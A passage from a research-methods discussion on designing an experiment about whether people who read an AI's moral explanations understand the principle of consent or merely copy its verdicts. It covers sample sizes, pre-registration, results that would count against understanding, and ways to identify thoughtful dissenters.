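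Writing more stories is cheaper than recruiting more people. If the experimenter uses all 24 stories about ordinary employees and gives each person a random selection, about 116 people per group are enough, even though each person still judges only eight conflict cases. Allowing for 15% to drop out before the delayed test raises the recruitment target to 137 per group, or about 820 people for all six groups. These figures are rough, so before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should simulate the whole experiment and check how often the planned analysis detects a 15-point benefit.

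### What to fix in advance

Before collecting any data, the experimenter should publish the regression model, the main comparison, and the values of P, S and A for every test case. The plan should also include how the analysis will treat people who drop out, and a rule that participants can be excluded only for things they did before the training.

It should also list the results that would count against understanding. One is that people who read explanations do better than the verdict-only control on match cases but not on conflict cases. Another is that bA is as large with explanations as without them, which would mean that reading explanations did not make people less likely to copy the AI's errors. A third is that the explanation group does well only when the test is openly part of the AI study, which would most likely be due to demand effects.

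Finding no significant difference on conflict cases would be weaker evidence. With a standard error of 5.4 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points in each direction, so an observed benefit of 2 points would be compatible with a true benefit of 12. To narrow the interval to 5 points in each direction, the experimenter would need more than four times as many people and stories.

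### The obedient learner and the dissenter

The hardest objection to answer is that an obedient learner can get a higher main score than a thoughtful one. An obedient learner who applies the principle perfectly gets all 16 cases right, as does someone who understands why consent matters, so recruiting more people can't help distinguish them.

Separating them requires cases where the principle's wording conflicts with its purpose, such as the one where the doctor opens an unconscious patient's records. The experimenter could add four such emergencies at the end of the test, along with four similar cases where the doctor could have asked for consent. A participant's score would be the percentage of emergencies in which she accepts what the doctor did, minus the same percentage for the other cases. Someone who sees why consent matters should score close to 100. The obedient learner would score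 0 because she condemns the doctor in all eight cases, and someone who accepts anything a doctor does would also score 0.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A learner might be following a broader rule picked up somewhere, such as "do what the patient would have wanted". The experimenter can make this less likely by using several kinds of exception that the AI never discussed, since a learner would need a separate rule for each. The experimenter also has to judge which exceptions are morally justified, and some thoughtful people will disagree.

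A learner might reject the principle for a good reason. Suppose she thinks that using someone's information without asking is fine if it can't hurt anyone, so she sees nothing wrong with the flowers or the birthday. Of the eight test cases without consent, she condemns only the two that could cause harm. She gets 10 of 16 right (63%), not much better than the 50% she would get by copying the AI's pattern.

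Asking participants which change would reverse their verdict could help identify the dissenter. Trattner proposes a multiple-choice version of this question for factual claims. For the manager who sends flowers without asking, the options might be that the patient had agreed, the sender was a temporary worker, it happened in an office, or the patient was hiding from a violent relative who could follow the delivery. The dissenter should choose the last. If she then condemns other uses that put someone in danger and accepts those that don't, she is judging by a reason of her own.

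The experimenter shouldn't change her main score, because she would be too tempted to find good reasons for dissent in whichever group she favoured. But coders who don't know which group each person was in can identify the consistent dissenters, who can then be counted by group. If 20% of people who read the AI's explanations are consistent dissenters, compared with 5% of those who saw only its verdicts, then the explanations made some people think about privacy in a way that counts as failure under the main score.
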